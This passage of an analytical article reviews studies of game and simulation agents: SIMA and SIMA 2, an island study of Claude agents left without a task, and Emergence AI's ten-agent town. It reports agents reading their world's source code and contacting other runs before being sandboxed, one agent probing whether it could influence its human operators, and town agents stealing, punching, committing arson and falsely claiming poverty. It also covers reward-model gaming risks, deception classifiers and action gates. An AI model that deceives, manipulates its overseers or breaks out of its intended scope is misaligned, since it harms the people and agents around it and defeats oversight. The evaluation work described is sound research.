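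Researchers do not yet know how often training produces a wrong goal by accident, and they created many of the published examples on purpose. Shah and colleagues propose measuring the frequency directly by changing, one at a time, the features that stayed fixed in training and counting how many changes make the agent pursue a different goal.

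## Agents given exact instructions and agents given no task: SIMA and Eko

Researchers found out what the CoinRun agent was pursuing by moving the coin. When an agent takes commands in words, an operator can leave the world as it is and change the words instead. The operator starts the agent from the same saved scene many times, sometimes with the command and sometimes without it, and compares how often the avatar takes a given action:

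$$\Delta = P(\text{action} \mid \text{command}) - P(\text{action} \mid \text{no command})$$

Suppose a villager sent to fetch wood flattens the neighbour's beans in 30% of runs. If it also flattens them in 30% of runs without an errand, the errand isn't the cause. If it flattens them in only 2% of runs without an errand, the errand caused most of the damage, although nobody told the villager to flatten the beans.

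The comparison also tests whether an agent follows instructions. If a villager fetches wood just as often without being told to, it isn't following the instruction, no matter how much wood it collects.

### Learning from people who give instructions

Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) describes agents in a virtual playhouse with furniture and toys. The researchers first recorded pairs of people in the playhouse, where one person, the setter, asked for something and the other, the solver, did it. The agents learned to imitate the solvers. People then marked moments of progress and error in recordings of the agents. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these marks and used it to train the agents further. A similar reward model had taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

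*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that agents trained with human feedback succeeded 92% as often as people in the same role. The agent trained by imitation succeeded at building towers 28% of the time, compared with 61% for people. Two rounds of feedback and training raised the agent's rate to 72%.

People's judgement was useful because instructions are vague. If someone asks for a ball to be put "close to the box", the closest place may be inside it, which is probably not what they meant. Google DeepMind also reports abilities its researchers had not anticipated, such as building rows of objects in two alternating colours. The agents were still acting within their instructions, because people had given them tasks that the researchers had not thought of.

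### SIMA without its instructions

SIMA, which Google DeepMind announced in March 2024, follows short instructions such as "climb the ladder" in commercial video games. Most of its tasks take about ten seconds. It receives the screen image and controls the main character through keyboard and mouse inputs. It learned from recordings of people playing in nine games and four research worlds.

An agent can complete some of these tasks by guessing. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), the paper on SIMA, gives the example of a scene with a carrot and a knife, where the obvious action is to cut the carrot. The researchers therefore added distracting objects to some test scenes and counted certain irrelevant actions as failures.

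Google DeepMind also trained a version of SIMA that received no language in training or in the tests. A chart in its *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) compares both versions with agents that each specialised in one game. SIMA scored around 165% of the specialists' result, and the version without language scored just above 30%. That version's behaviour was "appropriate but aimless". For example, it might gather resources when the task was to walk somewhere.

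In *No Man's Sky*, SIMA completed 34% of its tasks, the version without language completed 11%, and human players completed 60%. Even if SIMA completed every task that the other version did, those tasks account for only 11 of its 34 percentage points, so at least two thirds of its successes depended on language. The rest may not have, but an operator who saw only the 34% figure would have assumed that SIMA was following instructions every time it succeeded.

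This compares two agents, because the version without language was also trained differently. The comparison shows how much a player's ordinary habits can accomplish in these games, but it can't establish why SIMA took any particular action.

SIMA also uses a comparison of this kind while it plays. At each step, the program computes the network's scores for the possible actions twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

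$$\pi_{\text{CFG}} = \pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) + \lambda\,\big[\pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) - \pi(\text{image}, \cdot)\big]$$

Researchers call this classifier-free guidance, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Suppose the avatar is beside some berries and the instruction is to walk to a hut. With the instruction, picking berries and walking both score 2, so the agent is equally likely to do either. Without it, picking berries scores 3 and walking scores 1. If $\lambda$ is 1, the new scores are 1 for berries and 3 for walking, and the chance of walking rises from 50% to 88%. The guidance weakens the agent's habit of picking berries, but it can only strengthen an effect that the instruction already has.

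### From a sentence to key presses in SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (2025), a paper by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes a successor to SIMA built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini model. The model receives the instruction, a stream of images from the screen, and its own earlier reasoning and replies. It outputs text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into mouse clicks, small mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keyboard keys.

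The model can also write out reasoning before it acts. When a user asked the agent to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and went there.

Most of the training data came from human players, and the researchers collected it in two main ways. Some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. These descriptions served as the instructions, so they cannot have caused the actions. Others worked in pairs, with a setter giving instructions and a solver carrying them out. An agent that learned only from descriptions written afterwards might rely too heavily on what players usually do in a given scene.

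The researchers then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check. They also included training examples in which the player did nothing after completing a task, to teach the agent to stop. Under this approach, the villager should stop once the shed is full.

The researchers judged success in tests in three ways. In research worlds, a program read the positions of objects directly. Commercial games rarely give access to these positions, so a program looked for on-screen text, such as a message that appears when the player picks something up, or checked colours and key presses. Where neither method worked, five people watched a recording and rated it.

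An agent could trigger a message by accident and move on, so some tasks require the message to stay on the screen for several seconds, and in some the agent fails if it takes too many actions after finishing. These rules make it harder to succeed by luck, but they don't check everything the agent did along the way. An agent that pulled down a fence to get wood could still pass a test that checked only for the message "wood".

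### What SIMA 2 could and couldn't do

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA on average and came close to human players. It was noticeably weaker in combat. Hunting a deer in the game *Valheim*, for instance, requires a careful approach and then quick reactions if the deer runs.

The researchers also tested SIMA 2 on two games that were not in its training. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA did so in two. In *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA's. People who had never played the games also struggled, succeeding in about 19% of first attempts at a selection of the Minecraft tasks and 32% in *ASKA*.

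Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of tasks in the training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. This shows that the training was necessary for playing the games. The paper does not compare SIMA 2 with a version that received no instructions, so the results don't show how much its success depended on them.

In one demonstration, the researchers had Gemini Pro pass instructions to SIMA 2, and a user told the combined agent to do the opposite of the next instructions. It went left when the user said "Go right" and stayed on the ground when the user said "Jump". An agent that only did the obvious thing in each scene would not have behaved this way, but this is a single selected example with no success rate.

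Most of the failures that the researchers report are failures of skill. An avatar that wanders around looking for a campfire, for example, is still trying to follow its instruction. SIMA 2 has trouble with long tasks, remembers only a short stretch of play, and sometimes misjudges a complex scene or a precise mouse movement. In unfamiliar games, it often failed because it explored badly, while people often failed because they ran out of time.

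### Gemini as teacher and examiner

SIMA 2 can keep learning without human players. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that seems achievable, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a recording of the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

At first, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks in a fixed *ASKA* set. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

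This system could reward the wrong behaviour, because the scoring model sees only a video. An agent could learn to look successful without completing the task, as with the robot hand that moved between the camera and the object. The task setter, agent and scorer are all Gemini models, so they may make the same mistakes. If Gemini confused a rain collector with a barrel, the agent might walk to the barrel, the scorer might approve, and training would make the mistake more likely.

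As a precaution, the researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of recordings, although they used only a small set. The scoring also takes into account whether the agent avoided unnecessary actions. This could discourage some side effects, provided that they appear in the video and Gemini classifies them as unnecessary.

The paper reports no case in which SIMA 2 exploited its scorer. However, the scores on the *ASKA* tasks came from the same reward model that the agent had trained on, so they would have risen even if the agent had learned to fool it. In a separate, more convincing test, people gave instructions to an agent that had trained this way. It got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game, not the reward model, determines whether a player can build a shelter, so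 this result confirms that the agent had learned useful skills. It doesn't rule out that the agent had also learned bad habits.

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the announcement that preceded the paper, says the company initially gave access only to a small group of academics and game developers.

### Thirteen agents on an island

The version of SIMA without language could only repeat habits it had picked up from players. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT studied what a far more capable agent does without a task. They connected the coding assistant Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island and called the agent Eko.

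The island has raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest point is a column called the Spire. The agent receives a text description of every object and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Thirteen copies of the agent each spent 30 hours alone on separate copies of the island. Every hour, the program cleared each copy's conversation and put all the objects back, but the copy kept its files, including notes about what it had done and learned.

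The agents started from identical conditions and soon did different things. Eight reached the top of the Spire, and four built towers at least ten cubes high. Agent 12 laid out a different picture on the ground nearly every hour, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Agent 9 wrote its name in cubes, bowled the rock at ten "pins" and used the ring as a basketball hoop. After it accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart as a memorial. Some agents rested, answering each prompt to continue with a single full stop.

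Agent 10 tried to juggle two cubes and wrote a program that reported 50 successful rounds in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, since a thrown cube takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The program had been catching each cube again just after letting go. The agent cancelled the record, added a delay and managed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds. Agent 10 had set juggling as its own goal and rejected a result that raised the program's count without meeting that goal, whereas the boat in *CoastRunners* had no reason to reject points that it earned in the wrong way.

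The evidence for this is unusually good because the researchers published the recordings. The project's website, *Is this Machine Playing?*, lets anyone replay a run alongside the agent's words. The summaries of how each agent spent its time are less certain because a language model sorted the recordings into categories.

### A throw that the designers did not know about

Agent 1 knew that a cube thrown straight up from the ground reached a height of 19.55. It then threw one while jumping, expecting about 26, but the cube reached 32.24. The agent suspected that the cube had inherited some of its upward speed. If so, a throw on the way down should go lower than one from the ground. It tested this, and the cube reached only 16.27.

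The agent was right. The island's code sets the speed of a thrown object as

$$\vec v_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat d + 6\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}},$$

where $s$ is the chosen speed (at most 10), $\hat d$ the direction of the throw and $\hat y$ the upward direction. An avatar rising at 10 metres per second adds 3.5 to the cube's upward speed, and one falling at 10 takes 3.5 away.

Cloos and colleagues did not know this was possible. They had used another AI system, OpenAI's Codex, to write the island's code, and Codex added the last term although their description of the world had not mentioned it. Six of the thirteen agents discovered the effect and tested it. They found the technique through their own experiments on an island with no score, whereas the seekers in hide-and-seek found box surfing because training rewarded whatever helped them catch the hiders.

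### Erasing one piece of knowledge

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four tasks, one at a time, with an hour for each. They gave the same tasks to thirteen new agents with empty notes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers of five cubes, compared with two of the new ones. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, while the new agents averaged 3.5. The experienced agents did no better at building a single tall tower.

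The underlying model had not changed, so the difference had to come from the files. To find out which notes mattered, the researchers deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge and ran the edited and unedited agents five times each on every task. This test works like the earlier comparison with and without a command, except that it removes a note instead of the command.

| Agent | Deleted knowledge | Effect |
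|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock hard produces more cubes | Built two five-cube towers on average instead of six |
| 1 | Throwing during a jump sends a cube higher | Took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire, but put more objects there |
| 7 | Cubes must be thrown, not placed, to build a tower | Built taller towers |

Twelve cubes make only two towers of five, so agent 2's result is what one would expect without the rock technique. Its results on the other tasks did not change.

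Placing cubes works well, but Agent 7 had recorded that it was unreliable. According to *Is this Machine Playing?*, this false belief reduced its tower count about tenfold. An observer who saw only the avatar throwing cubes at a tower might have blamed poor skill or a strange goal. Agent 12 made a similar mistake when it marked as "verified" that jumping barely lifted the avatar. It advised its future self not to waste time on climbing, and it never stood on a raised platform.

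The researchers selected these three agents because their notes looked important, and they ran each condition only five times. But the effects are large and match the deleted notes. An operator can use the same method on any agent that keeps written notes, whereas the researchers who studied the maze agent had to change numbers inside its network.

### How much direction did the agents have?

The agents had no assigned task, but they had instructions. At the start of each session, the agent read that it was "a being living in your world". A file called SOUL.md described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring.

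To see how much this mattered, the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter opening text. They also gave the full instructions to agents that used other companies' models and coding assistants.

| Model | Personality file | Runs | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 13 | Wide range |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 5 | No clear difference in range |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 5 | Much narrower, and only one agent reported building a tower |
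| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 5 | Much narrower, and none reported making patterns on the ground |

So the personality file was neither necessary for the wide range of activities nor enough to produce it. The model seems to matter more, although the coding assistant changed along with it. Smaller Claude models also played less. Over the first ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on the researchers' measures of play. Another Claude model judged the agents without being told which was which, but it might still have given higher scores to behaviour like its own.

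In the runs without the file, the agents still had instructions to separate verified facts from hypotheses in their notes and to record what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. Agent 1 investigated its throws in much this way. The researchers did not test agents without these instructions.

The prompts to continue matter even more. The model often ended its turn, as if its work were done, and the program then replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Even with these prompts, agents in longer sessions became less active after a few hours, so the researchers restarted them every hour. Every agent in the study received some prompting, and an agent without any would probably have stopped early on. The study therefore shows what these agents choose when someone asks them to do anything they like, but not that they act when nobody asks them to.

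### The case for calling it play

Cloos and colleagues argue that the behaviour fits descriptions of play from philosophy and the study of animals. They look for four signs:

- The agents invented unnecessary rules. Agent 1 built a ring of eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.
- They returned to old activities in new forms, as agent 12 did with its pictures.
- They used objects in make-believe. Agent 10 arranged the cubes as a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in the position of the hour hand.
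- They pursued goals for their own sake and gave them up or changed them easily.

The researchers make no claim about whether the agents enjoy any of this.

One objection is that the direction came from training. The model learned from a great deal of human writing, including writing about bowling, sandcastles and memorials, and its developers then trained it to behave in certain ways. On this view, an agent given a ring and the word "curious" will imitate what a curious person would do with a ring.

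The researchers reply that imitation alone can't explain the results, because the island was new and the agents learned things there that helped them later. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents only repeated memorised examples, but it doesn't settle where their choice of activities came from. A model could take the idea of basketball from its training and still learn on the island how throws work there.

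The objection is also weaker than it seems. Evolution and upbringing shape what children play, and people still call it play. If "play" describes only a pattern of behaviour, the pattern's origin doesn't matter much. But several definitions the researchers cite require the player to take part voluntarily, and it is doubtful that an agent that receives "Please don't stop" whenever it tries to finish is doing so.

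### What could be out of scope without a task

The operators had invited the agents to do whatever they wanted, so almost nothing they did on the island could be out of scope. The clearest unwanted actions happened outside the island. In early runs, agents read the source code of their world, and some found other agents' runs and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were in an experiment and started writing notes about what it was testing. The researchers then put each agent in a sandbox that blocked access to everything except its own files and the island.

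Cloos and colleagues warn that training agents to play could make them less willing to follow instructions, though they did not measure this effect. They recommend keeping play to settings built for it. The agents did work on the four tasks when given them, but the behavior of one new agent shows that a distraction can be hard to tell from useful work.

The agent's task was to build as many five-cube towers as possible. After building two, it had only two cubes left and declared the goal complete. It then went exploring, climbed a small plateau "for fun" and brought back a rock. A new cube appeared nearby, so the agent threw the rock to see whether it could make more cubes. It eventually finished with five towers. SIMA 2's limit on actions after a task seems complete would have stopped the agent at two.

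## Ten language-model agents in a virtual town: Emergence World

Each Eko agent had an island to itself, so it had nobody to rob or attack. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, put ten agents in one simulated town, gave them tools for robbery and assault, and left them to run for 15 days. The researchers work for Emergence AI in New York. The company's chief executive says in Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026) that it mainly studies autonomous AI systems for businesses.

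The researchers built five copies of the town. In four of them, one language model ran all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, the mixed world, Gemini and Grok ran three agents each, and Claude and GPT-5-mini ran two each. The agents' names, roles, tools and starting resources were the same in every world.

### Living on credits

The town has more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library, a police station and homes. Its weather follows New York's, and the agents can read the news and search the internet. They act only by calling tools, and the software discards anything else they write. There are more than 120 tools, for actions such as walking, blogging, voting and hugging. The researchers count three of the available actions as crimes: punching another agent, stealing its credits and setting fire to a building.

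An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it has to go home and spend credits, of which it starts with three. Every few days, the agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves more credits. They can also give each other credits or steal up to ten at a time. Agents have three other needs, called knowledge, self-care and influence.

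Any agent can propose a law, a new tool, or the creation or removal of an agent. A proposal passes if 70% of the agents vote for it, which is seven votes when all ten are alive. The proposer's vote counts automatically. A separate program then carries out the decision. Each agent also keeps a record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships, so it can act on something that happened a week earlier.

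### Five towns, five outcomes

The table uses the crime counts in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's post about the study.

| World | Survivors | Recorded crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | Passed many laws, nearly always by large majorities |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| Grok | 0 of 10 | 183 | All agents died in about four days |
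| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | All agents died within seven days |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | Crime levelled off after seven agents had died |

In the Grok world, fighting began within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched one called Anchor, which punched back in the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Chains of retaliation like this continued until the world ended.

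The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but they died because they failed to do what they needed to survive. Their world would rank second best on crime figures alone.

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. They added 32 articles to the town's constitution, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that research claims must be testable. The prompt for every agent included an instruction to weigh proposals critically and "not simply vote 'for' everything". The Claude agents may therefore have departed from this instruction, unless nearly all the proposals deserved support.

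### Mira and Flora

In the most widely repeated story, two agents called Mira and Flora labelled each other romantic partners, lost faith in the town's government and set fire to several buildings. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Mira came to regret this and the pair separated. Mira then cast the deciding vote for its own removal from the town. It described the vote in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

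This probably happened in the mixed world, as ThePrint reports, although *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, a Romanian report, places the couple in the all-Gemini world. All ten agents in the Gemini world were alive at the end, so the town cannot have removed Mira there, whereas seven agents in the mixed world died. The Romanian report could be right only if the story came from a run that the company hasn't published. Gemini ran both Mira and Flora in the mixed world, which may explain the discrepancy.

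The prompts and tools make the events less mysterious. "Romantic partner" was one of 20 labels that agents could assign to each other, and the prompt urged them to hug, kiss and flirt, on the grounds that physical gestures are more memorable than words. The designers had also provided the procedure for removing an agent by vote, but they had not asked for an agent to use it on itself. The diary shows how the model described the vote, but it doesn't show that the model experienced anything, or even that the stated reason caused the vote.

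Emergence AI also reports that Mira began testing whether its public notices could influence the human operators, which nobody had explicitly programmed it to do. But Mira's role was to run social experiments "to understand and influence agent behavior", so experimenting on the operators as well was fairly close to its instructions.

### What the agents read about crime

Emergence AI writes that explicit rules barred all the agents from theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. According to ThePrint, the company said the agents had clear rules against crime and "violated all of them". Akkil and colleagues published the prompts, so anyone can compare these statements with what the agents read.

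| Action | What the agents read about it |
|---|---|
| Punching | One of several ways to restore influence, followed by "Physical violence is criminal" |
| Stealing | Possible, but "not recommended", illegal and risky if caught |
| Arson | "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos" |
| Deception | No rule in the common prompt or in the original constitution |

According to the paper, the rules reached the agents partly through the constitution, but none of the constitution's five original articles mentions theft, violence, arson, deception or hoarding. They deal with voting, contributions to the town, changes of identity and credits. The paper is also inconsistent about deception, which it lists as an explicit prohibition but later puts in a category of acts that break no explicit rule.

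Some of the roles also encouraged confrontation. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", was told to create real stakes through means including "physical confrontations". Blackbox was told to gather information, turn it into leverage and "take what you can". Flora, who managed resources, was told to use them to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". The instructions for all agents included a warning that they would lose energy and influence through empty talk.

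Calling something a crime is also different from forbidding it. In many games, a player may steal and then face the consequences, and the words "your character" in the arson tool suggest a game of this kind. Akkil and colleagues say they included the three tools to create moral dilemmas and to see whether agents would use them. The agents were told that arson is an extreme crime, to be used only by a character bent on revenge. This describes when to commit arson, unlike the clear prohibition given to a villager who is told never to cut the apple trees.

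The agents took actions that their instructions described as criminal but also made available to them. For arson, the instructions came close to giving conditional permission. Saying that the agents "broke explicit rules" therefore overstates the case.

### Why the prompts are not the whole explanation

Ten Claude agents had the same instructions for 15 days and committed no recorded crime, so the instructions did not force agents to punch, steal or burn. Agents could also restore influence by writing a good blog post or hugging someone, and they could earn credits by presenting work. The agents' needs explain theft better than they explain arson, because the prompt does not list arson as a way to gain influence and setting a fire earns no credits.

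The roles also explain less than one might expect. Gemini ran Anchor, Mira and Flora in the mixed world. Anchor's role came closest to an instruction to use violence, but Anchor committed violations in 0.6% of its actions, compared with 3.1% for Mira and 7.8% for Flora. Akkil and colleagues compared the same role under different models. The risk researcher, Kade, committed violations in 3.6% of its actions under Grok in the Grok world and 0.07% under Claude in the mixed world. They conclude that the rates depend on the model, not the role. But the model doesn't fully explain the rates either, since Flora's was 13 times Anchor's and both ran on Gemini.

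The Claude result shows that the choice of model made a large difference, but it doesn't show that the rules were clear. One model can treat an ambiguous instruction as a ban while another treats it as an invitation to play a part. Akkil and colleagues varied only the model. To find out how much the wording mattered, a researcher would have to keep the model the same and change the prompt, for example by replacing the description of arson with "Never set fire to a building". If Gemini agents then stopped burning buildings, the original wording was largely responsible. If they continued, they would be breaking an unambiguous rule.

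According to the Romanian report, the company's chief executive has another explanation: over long chains of decisions, a model's reasoning becomes so complex that the original safety instructions get lost. This explanation doesn't fit the published record well. The software rebuilds the whole prompt before every turn, including the remarks about violence and theft, and shows each tool's description when the agent chooses a tool. The Grok agents also started fighting on the first day, much too early for the instructions to have been lost this way.

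### Different models in the same town

In the mixed world, Mira and Flora committed 216 (91%) of the 237 violations that the paper lists. The two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, committed three between them in 8,168 actions.

Kade committed all three violations on the tenth day. By then, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade sent Flora a threatening message about the fires, then stole from Flora twice. In the all-Claude world, Kade had committed no violations in 1,826 actions.

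Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Emergence AI goes further and writes that "Claude-based agents" adopted intimidation and theft, and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Only one of the two Claude agents did so. The counts are also too small to show a change. If Kade had the same rate of violations in both worlds, the chance of seeing none in the Claude world would be

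$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{4122}\right)^{1826} \approx 26\%,$$

where 4,122 is the number of Kade's actions in the mixed world. Since the three violations belonged to one episode, it is fairer to count them as a single event, which raises the chance to about 64%.

Kade's message is better evidence than the counts, because in it Kade names the fires as the grievance. But it suggests retaliation, which doesn't require a change in norms. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude world, so nobody knows what Kade would have done there. The researchers could test this by having the software burn down a Claude agent's house on the first day, before its neighbours can influence it. If the agent still retaliates, it didn't learn to do so from them.

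The largest difference between the worlds was in the other direction. The table gives violations as a share of each model's actions.

| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained the Grok agents. That is possible, but an agent that simply tends to hit back would produce the same pattern. Suppose one agent punches another, the victim hits back with probability $q$, and the attacker answers each such blow with probability $p$. The average number of punches in the fight is

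$$1 + q + qp + q^2p + \dots = \frac{1+q}{1-pq}.$$

If two agents each hit back 90% of the time, a fight that starts with one punch has ten punches on average. If the victim hits back only 10% of the time, the average falls to 1.2, although the attacker is as aggressive as before. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of model and role, because Grok played all ten roles in its own world and only three in the mixed one.

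The finding still matters to an operator who wants to predict how an agent will behave among unfamiliar agents. Testing each model only among copies of itself would have made Grok look about ten times as violent as it was in a mixed group, and would not have revealed Kade's retaliation. The remedy depends on the cause. The operator has to watch for gradual change if agents absorb bad norms, but may only need to stop the provocation if they retaliate.

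### How many crimes?

Emergence AI counts 352 crimes in the mixed world, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Both figures are for a run in which seven agents died. The paper defines a crime as a successful punch, theft or arson, but the 237 include Kade's threat, so the breakdown seems to count intimidation too. That makes the gap harder to explain, because a broader definition should produce a higher number.

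The paper also gives two figures for Flora's fires, 28 in its breakdown and 56 in an appendix. The breakdown lists 55 fires for all the agents in the mixed world combined, so the larger figure may be a count for the whole town, mistakenly attributed to Flora. Either way, Flora and Mira started nearly all of them. Live Science attributes the 683 crimes in the Gemini world to ten agents in one paragraph and to a single agent in another.

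The discrepancies don't change which worlds were violent, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact totals. The researchers have released the logs, so outsiders can recount.

### Logs, a classifier and a ledger

Crimes that agents commit through a dedicated tool are easy to detect. The software records who made each call, when, against whom and whether it succeeded, so a program can count the successful calls without interpreting anything.

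Agents can lie in a conversation, a message or a blog with the same tools they use to tell the truth, so the choice of tool doesn't reveal a lie. Akkil and colleagues therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to review all 70,489 recorded actions in batches of 50 and flag deliberate falsehoods. They then checked each flag against the credit ledger, which lists every payment, theft and reward, and against the records of votes and other actions.

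Most of the confirmed lies were about money. Suppose an agent with three credits tells five neighbours that it has none left and will shut down unless someone sends it one. The ledger would show that the claim is false. The classifier would count five lies, one for each neighbour, although there was only one episode. The 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes.

| World | Flags for deception | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
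|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit confirmed fewer than half of the classifier's 81 flags. In some of the false alarms, the classifier mistook an agent's truthful report of a theft or fire for a fabrication, so an operator who relied on the flags would have punished agents for accurate reports. In the declared experiments, Claude agents agreed to spread a false claim and measure how the town reacted. The researchers did not decide whether this counts as misconduct, which depends on the operator's view of such research.

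The Claude world had no recorded crime but the most confirmed deceptions, all 18 of them false claims of poverty. This was a fault in agents that otherwise behaved well, but the Claude world ran for 15 days and the Grok world for about four, so both had roughly one confirmed deception a day. The prompt also gave each agent a rough indication of its neighbours' credits, so some of the agents who received these appeals might have been able to tell that something was wrong.

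The same records helped the researchers distinguish offers from completed deals. In the Grok world, agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five worlds, the researchers could confirm only two traded votes and no completed bribes. In one of the two vote trades, an agent received credits for its vote, then publicly rejected the deal and returned the credits.

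A ledger can show that a statement is false, but not whether the speaker knew it was false. Akkil and colleagues list a claim about Lux, an agent that did not exist, as misinformation. But they also report that the town had voted to create Lux and that its records marked the proposal as carried out, although Lux never appeared. An agent that mentioned Lux may have believed those records. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for false claims about an agent's own money, because the prompt includes its balance at every turn.

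The audit also covers only the actions that the classifier flagged, so it can't catch lies that the classifier missed. The classifier read at most the first 300 characters of each action's details, and its only context was the other actions in the same batch. When a batch failed, the program recorded all 50 actions as innocent. Four batches failed in the Claude world and four in the Grok world.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

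Akkil and colleagues note that the worlds had clearly diverged within a week, and think early signs could predict later trouble. Emergence AI is more pessimistic in its post, writing that such societies reach tipping points and that watching and then intervening may be too slow.

The classifier's daily totals, which include lies, attempted crimes and mentions of crimes, give some support to both. On the first day it flagged 51 actions in the Grok world, 14 in the Gemini world, 5 in the mixed world and none in the other two. Those counts would have been a useful warning about Grok and Gemini. The mixed world looked much calmer, with 47 flags after four days, but it had 162 on 8 April alone. The flags would also have given an operator little warning that the GPT-5-mini agents were about to die of inactivity. With only one published run for each world, nobody can yet say how often an early warning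 would be right.

### Making an action impossible

Everything described so far detects an action after it has happened. Emergence World also has action gates, which the town's software applies whenever an agent calls a tool. For example, a call to file a complaint fails unless the agent is at the police station. Some other tools require an invitation or another agent's consent.

Because the agents can act only through tools, no action can bypass this check. A model may or may not follow a sentence in its prompt, and Akkil and colleagues argue that operators should not depend on the sentence alone. They cite a theoretical result that a suitable prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model gives some probability, however small, and other results on the limits of filtering what models read and write. By this argument, training and filters can make misuse rarer but can't guarantee that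 it won't happen, while a gate makes it "uncallable".

The argument is sound for actions that ordinary code can recognise. Nothing in the town depended on arson, so the designers could have removed the tool. If they wanted agents to be able to demolish a building, they could have required a passed proposal that named it. Flora's requests to start a fire would then have failed, and an operator who logged them could still have seen the repeated attempts.

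The study did not test whether gates on the violent tools would reduce harm. The researchers left those tools open in every world, so there is no gated world for comparison. An agent had to meet only physical conditions to use them, such as being close to the victim or at the building, which made the crimes realistic without restricting them. The case for gates therefore rests on how the software works, not on any measured reduction in harm. It is strong for arson, which a gate would prevent entirely by design, but weaker for total harm in the town, because nobody knows what Flora would have done instead.

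Gates also cannot stop deception, the conduct in which the Claude agents did worst. The tool for paying another agent checks only that the payer has enough credits, so a payment prompted by a lie passes. To block lies, a gate would have to judge the meaning of a message, which would make it a filter, with the limits that the researchers describe. A designer could check a claim such as "I have no credits" against the ledger before delivering it, but agents can phrase an appeal in countless ways.

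A harmful decision can also satisfy every condition. Emergence AI ran a second study in the summer of 2026. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their peers. If the town used the same voting rule, a gate would have confirmed that enough agents had voted and allowed the removal.

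Emergence AI concludes in its post that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a basic layer of autonomous AI. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always meets its specification. For a gate, the proof would show that no call can get through unless the conditions hold, but not that they are the right conditions. The same limit applies to shields, which block moves using a model of the world. The company develops autonomous systems and has a commercial interest in how people make them safe, but its argument can be judged on its merits. Akkil and colleagues present gates as one layer of protection alongside training, oversight and outside monitoring.

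### One published run per world

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and say that the general course of events was the same, though the numbers varied. They report one run of each, which they chose as representative, and make no statistical claims about which model is best. They used mostly cheaper models because running ten agents for two weeks is expensive, so the results don't show how each company's strongest model would have behaved.

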